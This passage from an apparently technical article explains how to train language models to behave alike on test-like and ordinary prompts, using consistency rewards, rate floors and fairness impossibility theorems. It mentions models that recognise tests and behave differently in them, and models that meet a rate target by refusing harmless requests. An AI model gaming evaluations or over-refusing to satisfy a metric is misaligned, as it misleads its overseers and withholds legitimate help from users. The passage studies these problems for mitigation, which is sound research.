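Other approaches change the tests or the model's attitude to them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tries to make tests look like real use. On three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognised a test, the rates in simulated use were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations, much closer than in traditional tests. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* trains models on documents about helping evaluators form accurate beliefs. This closed 70% to 100% of the gap between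 tests and ordinary use in five of eight settings. Like a reference based on ordinary prompts, this training aims to make tests accurate and doesn't by itself make the model safer.

### Fixing the level as well as the difference

The optional second reward that Imran and colleagues describe keeps the reference rate from drifting. Each response to a reference prompt earns

r_anchor = −(p − p₀)(T(y) − p),

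where p is the current rate on that prompt and p₀ is the rate before training. If the rate has drifted from 30% to 50%, a response that shows the behaviour earns −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1 and any other response earns +0.1, so training pushes the rate back down. A weight α sets the balance between the two aims. Responses to reference prompts earn α times the anchor reward, and responses to the other prompts earn 1 − α times the consistency reward.

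The anchor preserves the original level even when it is bad. In the example with harmful requests, it would hold the rate on ordinary prompts at 10%. A developer could replace p₀ with a chosen target, such as zero. The anchor reward would then lower the rate on ordinary prompts, and the consistency reward would make the rate on test-like prompts match it. This still controls only the behaviour that T measures, so the model could meet the target by refusing harmless requests as well.

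A separate reward for quality can prevent that if it detects refusals and empty answers. Phan and colleagues' helpfulness score does this for political questions, and a developer could use correctness in the same way for questions with known answers. Consistency training then needs labels or a reliable judge, so it loses the advantage of needing only the model's own responses.

A developer can also set a floor. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints*, which require every group's rate to reach an acceptable level. With the fairness toolkit *OxonFair* (2024), a developer can require, for example, that a classifier catch at least 70% of true cases in each group. If a model is right on 80% of clean prompts and 60% of cued ones, a floor of 80% on both prevents it from closing the gap by getting worse on the clean prompts. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025)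 describes a similar approach that requires equality between groups and also sets a separate baseline for each group, so that the better-off group isn't made worse off.

The floor has to apply to each rate directly. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that a rule requiring the same share of each group to reach a threshold can still lead to levelling down, because the shares can become equal by falling in every group. Similarly, a model could meet a requirement to give equally many helpful answers with and without the cue by giving none.

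## When do the constraints conflict with accuracy and with each other?

Suppose a model reads claims that users make and endorses or rejects each one. The cue is a stated credential, such as "I'm a pharmacist". In real traffic, the base rates of true claims are 70% with a credential and 50% without one. A model that judged every claim correctly would endorse 70% of the claims with a credential and 50% of the others. It would fail aggregate parity by 20 percentage points, even if it paid no attention to the credential. With this traffic, the model can have equal rates only if it makes mistakes. If the developer instead tests each claim both with and without a credential, the base rates are equal and the conflict disappears.

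### The price of equal endorsement rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how large the mistakes must be. If a classifier accepts two groups at the same rate, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the base rates:

Err₁ + Err₀ ≥ |p₁ − p₀| = 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

Here p₁ and p₀ are the base rates with and without the credential, and Err₁ and Err₀ are the shares of claims that the model judges wrongly. A model with no errors endorses claims at the base rate, and each error changes the number of endorsed claims by one, so the endorsement rate can't differ from the base rate by more than the error rate. If the model endorses a share q of the claims in both groups, Err₁ is at least |0.7 − q| and Err₀ is at least |q − 0.5|. These add up to at least 0.2 for any value of q.

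A model can reach this minimum in several ways. It can endorse 60% of each group by rejecting one in seven true claims with a credential and endorsing one in five false claims without one. It can also endorse 50% of each group by judging every claim without a credential correctly and rejecting two in seven true claims with a credential. At least one group always has an error rate of 10% or more.

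The bound gives both groups the same weight, whatever their size. If only a tenth of claims come with a credential, a model that gets 20% of those wrong and makes no other mistakes has an overall error rate of 2%. Training that minimises overall error would favour this model, although all its mistakes fall on users who state a credential.

Allowing a small difference in endorsement rates lowers the minimum sum of the error rates by the same amount. With a tolerance of 5 points, that sum is still at least 0.15. A more capable model doesn't help, because the bound holds for every algorithm and a perfectly accurate model would violate parity.

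### Equal error rates and equal reliability

A developer could give up equal endorsement rates and instead require that the model make mistakes equally often with and without the credential, and that its judgements be equally reliable in both cases. A perfect model would meet both requirements, but most imperfect models can't.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for models that give probabilities. Applied to claims, their three conditions are:

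- *Calibration within groups*: the model is calibrated both with and without the credential, so its probabilities match how often the claims are true.
- *Balance for the positive class*: true claims receive the same average probability with and without the credential.
- *Balance for the negative class*: false claims also receive the same average probability with and without it.

The theorem is that a model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal.

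To see why, let y be the average probability that the model gives to true claims and x the average it gives to false ones. By the two balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. By calibration, the average probability in each group equals its base rate. Therefore

0.7y + 0.3x = 0.7 and 0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5.

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions. The simplest is to give every claim the base rate as its probability, which meets all three conditions but does not distinguish true claims from false ones.

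For example, suppose a model is calibrated in both groups and gives every claim a probability of either 80% or 20%. To match the base rates, it must give 80% to five-sixths of the claims with a credential and to half of those without one. False claims then receive an average probability of 53% with a credential and 32% without.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can nearly meet all three conditions only if it predicts nearly perfectly or the base rates are nearly equal. When base rates differ, calibration alone rules out equal average probabilities, because a calibrated model's averages must match the base rates, here 70% and 50%.

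A similar conflict affects models that only endorse or reject. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, related four quantities, which for claims are:

- the base rate, p
- the precision, PPV, which is the share of endorsed claims that are true
- the false negative rate, FNR, which is the share of true claims that the model rejects
- the false positive rate, FPR, which is the share of false claims that it endorses.

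The endorsed true claims make up a share p(1 − FNR) of all claims. For each of these, the model endorses (1 − PPV)/PPV false claims. Multiplying the two gives the endorsed false claims as a share of all claims, and dividing by 1 − p gives them as a share of the false ones:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose precision is 0.8 in both groups and the model endorses 80% of true claims in both. For 1,000 claims of each kind, the numbers are:

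| | With a credential | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 700 | 500 |
| True claims endorsed | 560 | 400 |
| False claims | 300 | 500 |
| False claims endorsed | 140 | 100 |
| Share of false claims endorsed | 47% | 20% |

An endorsement is equally reliable in both groups, but a user who is wrong is more than twice as likely to hear that they are right if they state a credential. The developer could lower the rate for wrong users with a credential from 47% to 20% by having the model endorse only 60 of their 300 false claims. Precision with a credential would then rise to 90%, so an endorsement would be more reliable for users who state a credential than for those who don't.

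Chouldechova derived the identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both were right. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a rating with equal precision for both groups could not also have equal error rates.

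### Why prompt pairs avoid the conflict

In a set of prompt pairs, each claim appears once without the credential and once with it. The credential doesn't change whether the claim is true, so the base rates are exactly equal. With equal base rates, Zhao and Gordon's minimum falls to zero, and the second exception to Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies. A model that judges every claim correctly endorses both versions of a claim or neither, so its endorsement rates match on every pair. Adding the credential to a random half of the claims works almost as well, since the base rates then differ only by chance.

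The credential must not change the claim itself. "My patients tolerate this drug well" is a different claim if the user has no patients.

Ignoring a credential that someone added at random does not reduce accuracy on the test, because the credential carries no information about which claims are true. In real traffic, ignoring a credential can reduce accuracy, because the credential is evidence that a model could use when it is unsure.

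Pairs also help to explain differences that appear in traffic. The model in the table might endorse 47% of false claims with a credential because it gives credentials too much weight, or because professionals' false claims are more convincing than other people's. A tester can check by adding a credential to the 500 false claims that came without one. If the model still endorses about 20% of them, the credential isn't making it more likely to endorse these claims. If the share rises to 47%, the credential alone caused the increase.

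The conflict returns whenever a developer compares different requests, which often happens when the cue is a sign of a test. Suppose half the requests in a safety test are harmful, compared with 2% in ordinary use. If the model refused equally often in both, its error rates in the two settings would add up to at least 0.48. A good model would refuse much more often in the test than in ordinary use, so a large gap in refusal rates alone is no evidence that the model recognises tests.

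The symmetric form of rate matching that Imran and colleagues propose doesn't remove this problem, because a set's average rate is a sensible target only if the model should behave the same way on every prompt in the set. If a set contained one true claim and one false claim, the model should always endorse the true one and never the false one, but the symmetric target would be 50% for both.

### Treating claims alike or groups alike

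An instance-level constraint implies aggregate parity on a fixed set of prompt pairs, but the two can conflict in real traffic. A perfect model could give the same response to every claim with and without a credential and still endorse 20 percentage points more of the claims that arrive with one.

Dwork and colleagues used the *earthmover distance* between the two groups to work out how far apart the rates can be. The earthmover distance is the smallest average distance between matched members that can be achieved by matching members of the first group with members of the second.

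Individual fairness limits the difference in treatment between two matched members to the distance between them. The gap between the groups' average treatment therefore can't exceed the average distance. Dwork and colleagues also proved that if no distance is greater than 1, some individually fair rule produces a gap as large as the earthmover distance.

For claims, the distance can be defined as 0 between two true claims or two false ones and 1 between a true claim and a false one, regardless of credentials. Matching the claims that have a credential with those that don't then requires pairing 20 true claims in every 100 with false ones. The earthmover distance between the groups is therefore 0.2, so an individually fair model can have a gap of up to 20 points, and the perfect model has a gap of 20. On prompt pairs, the earthmover distance is zero, so the gap is also zero.

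Requiring both kinds of fairness in real traffic makes the model useless. Suppose it must treat all true claims alike and all false claims alike, with or without a credential. If it endorses a share t of the true claims and a share f of the false ones, equal rates require

0.7t + 0.3f = 0.5t + 0.5f,

which holds only if t = f. The model then endorses true and false claims equally often. The best it can do is endorse everything, with error rates of 30% and 50%. These add up to 0.8, four times the minimum for parity alone. Dwork and colleagues describe a similar collapse in an example about loan advertisements, where the rules that remained were trivial ones such as showing everyone the same advertisement.

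One proposed alternative keeps parity but requires similar treatment only within each group. It maps each member of one group to members of the other, keeping the distance as short as possible, and treats that member as they are treated. Here, every true claim with a credential would have a two-in-seven chance of being treated as a false one. The endorsement rate would be 50% in both groups. The error rates would be 20% with a credential and zero without, which reaches Zhao and Gordon's minimum. But the model would reject some true claims because the user stated a credential, so it would no longer ignore the cue.

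The same thing happens when a model works from probabilities. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proved that the best rule without a fairness constraint applies one threshold to everyone, while the best rule under statistical parity generally needs a separate threshold for each group. Under statistical parity, a model might have to be 60% sure of a claim before endorsing it if the user states a credential, but only 40% sure if the user doesn't. It would then reject a claim it considered 50% likely to be true from a user who stated a credential, and endorse the same claim from a user who didn't.

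One study compared rules for detaining 30% of defendants before trial, using data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. A single risk threshold for everyone detained 39% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Under statistical parity, which requires equal detention rates for both groups, 17% of the detained defendants would have been released under the single threshold, and estimated violent crime by released defendants was 9% higher.

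A developer without prompt pairs might try to avoid these problems by selecting traffic so that equal shares of claims are true in both groups. That removes the obstacle the theorems identify, but the rates can still differ. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that two groups with the same average risk can have different rates under a single threshold if risk is more spread out in one of them. Suppose half the claims in each group are true, and the model assigns a probability of 90% or 10% to claims with a credential and 60% or 40% to the others. If it endorses only claims above 80%, it endorses half of the first group and none of the second. Prompt pairs prevent this as well, because a model that ignores the credential gives both versions of a claim the same probability.

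Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, ask whether a compromise is possible. They start from a model's scores and look for the smallest adjustment, measured by squared error, that makes the two groups' distributions equal. When the groups are the same size, the solution averages the two groups' scores at each rank. For example, the two median scores move to their midpoint, and so do the two 90th-percentile scores.

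Suppose the scores for claims with a credential are 0.2 higher at every rank. The adjustment then subtracts 0.1 from those scores and adds 0.1 to the scores for claims without one. If a claim with a credential and a claim without one both scored 0.6, they end up at 0.5 and 0.7. Xu and Strohmer describe this as treating people alike by their *relative* position within their own group, whereas individual fairness compares their *absolute* position among everyone.

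They proved that the best adjustment conflicts with the usual form of individual fairness, in which the difference between two results may be at most K times the difference between the original scores. No value of K is large enough, because the results can differ even when the original scores are equal. Partial adjustments that reduce the gap as efficiently as possible conflict with it too. The only exception is when the scores already satisfy parity.

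A looser form of individual fairness allows some adjustment, because it requires only that scores less than ε apart end up less than δ apart. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.15, the full adjustment in the example still fails, because two scores almost 0.05 apart can end up almost 0.25 apart. Closing half the gap meets the requirement, because it moves each score by only 0.05 and so keeps the results within 0.15 of each other.

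This compromise is of little use for cues because it works by letting the credential itself change the result by up to δ. A developer who wants the model to ignore the credential has already ruled that out.

### Why the base rates differ

Whether equal rates are a sensible target also depends on why more of the claims with a credential are true. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, describe three causes of such a difference. For each, they identify a group criterion that a predictor meets if and only if it is counterfactually fair, meaning that changing the protected attribute would leave the prediction unchanged. Translated to credentials, the cases are:

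| Cause of the difference | Example | Criterion equivalent to ignoring the credential |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Labellers trust professionals and mark some of their false claims as true | Equal endorsement rates |
| Selection on the label | Professionals delete their false posts before anyone collects the data | Equal error rates, among true claims and among false ones |
| Selection on the predictors | A forum lets professionals post only on well-understood topics | Equally reliable judgements in both groups |

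In the first case, the labels are wrong and the extra true claims don't exist. If 70% of claims in one group and 50% in the other are labelled true, but the real rate is 50% in both, a model that endorses half the claims in each group may make no mistakes. Zhao and Gordon's bound still holds, but the errors it bounds are disagreements with the labellers.

Anthis and Veitch also show that a model can ignore the attribute without losing accuracy on the population it is meant for. If the difference comes only from selection on the inputs, the counterfactually fair predictor that is most accurate on the biased data is also the most accurate predictor overall on data without that selection. The same holds for selection on the label if the overall share of positive labels stays the same. If a developer's logs contain such a bias, making the model ignore the attribute may therefore lower its accuracy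 on the logs but maintain or even improve it on the intended population.

These equivalences are of limited use for cues because they assume that nothing influences both the attribute and the rest of the record. That is reasonable for race, which few other variables in a model would cause. But in the credential example, expertise probably leads people both to state a credential and to make better claims. This violates the assumption, so none of the three criteria can replace a direct test.

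They also assume that no causal effects cancel exactly, which is a risky assumption for a model trained to equalise its overall rates.

Anthis and Veitch also build a counterfactually fair predictor by computing the prediction under each value of the attribute and taking a weighted average. A developer who can write both versions of a prompt could do the same. If a model gives a claim a probability of 80% when the prompt includes a credential and 60% when it doesn't, an equally weighted average would be 70% for both versions.

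*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) argues that the two kinds of fairness don't conflict in principle. They seem to conflict because people haven't said what they believe caused a disparity. In one example, a college sees that applicants from group A have lower test scores than applicants from group B. If the college believes that discrimination lowers group A's scores by an average of 100 points, it can correct for that injustice with a group measure that equalises admission rates, or with an individual measure that treats a score of 1500 from group A as similar to 1600 from group B. If the college believes that the difference comes from the applicants' own choices, it has no reason to correct for it with either measure.

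Binns also points out that individual fairness still generalises about people. It treats everyone with the same recorded features alike, and in that sense it is group fairness with very small groups.

This argument suggests that a developer will rarely have good reason to want all the criteria at once, although the theorems still hold and a model can't meet incompatible criteria together. The argument is convincing for cues. Equal shares of jobs or college places can matter in themselves, for example as a remedy for past exclusion, but equal endorsement of claims with and without a credential matters only as a sign that the model ignores the credential. It is an unreliable sign when claims in one group are true more often than in the other, because a model that ignores the credential and judges well will then endorse the two groups at different rates.

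### Allowing small differences

The theorems on error rates and reliability concern exact equality, which few developers need. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, studied what happens if the groups may differ slightly on each measure. They first looked at accuracy, the false positive rate and the false negative rate, with a tolerance of γ on each. When the base rates differ by ε, the share of all possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates that a model could have is

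4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε².

In the credential example, ε is 0.2, so a tolerance of 5 points allows 1 − 0.25 = 75% of the pairs. A model qualifies if its false positive and false negative rates are within about 50 points of each other.

Precision is harder to equalise than accuracy. Bell and colleagues counted the feasible combinations of precision and the two error rates on a grid of whole percentages. Across all base rates, the number rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many feasible combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

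The credential example is right at that limit, and a tolerance of 5 points isn't enough for the model in the table. If the developer uses the whole tolerance and keeps the averages at 0.8, precision is 0.825 with a credential and 0.775 without, and the model endorses 77.5% of true claims with a credential and 82.5% without. It still endorses 38% of false claims with a credential and 24% without, a gap of 14 points. A tolerance of 10 points would be enough for this model, and a somewhat better model would meet the 5-point tolerance. For example, with precision of 0.91 with a credential and 0.86 without, and with 80% and 85% of true claims endorsed, the false positive rates would be 18% and 14%.

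This is compatible with Kleinberg and colleagues' approximate theorem, under which a model has to approach perfect prediction or equal base rates as the tolerance shrinks towards zero. With a tolerance of 5 points, it can still be some way from both.

Bell and colleagues also tested 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets, looking for selections of people that met all the constraints with at least 30% errors among those selected. When the groups' base rates were similar, they often found one for every selection size. They found none for one outcome on a German-language test in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. So a difference below 20 points doesn't guarantee that a suitable selection exists, especially when both rates are far from 50%. In a diabetes dataset with base rates of 90% for women and 45% for men, suitable selections had to cover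 5% to 10% of the patients.

These results show that a suitable selection exists. They don't show that a model can find it, because the search used the true outcomes, which a model has to predict.

Tolerances also help less when a developer checks small subgroups. Bell and colleagues prove that dividing groups further, for instance by race and sex together, never reduces the largest difference in base rates and usually increases it. The same would happen if a developer divided real traffic by both credential and topic. Prompt pairs keep the base rates equal in every subgroup, as long as both versions of a claim fall into the same subgroup. The tolerance then only has to cover sampling error and however much influence the developer will accept from the credential.
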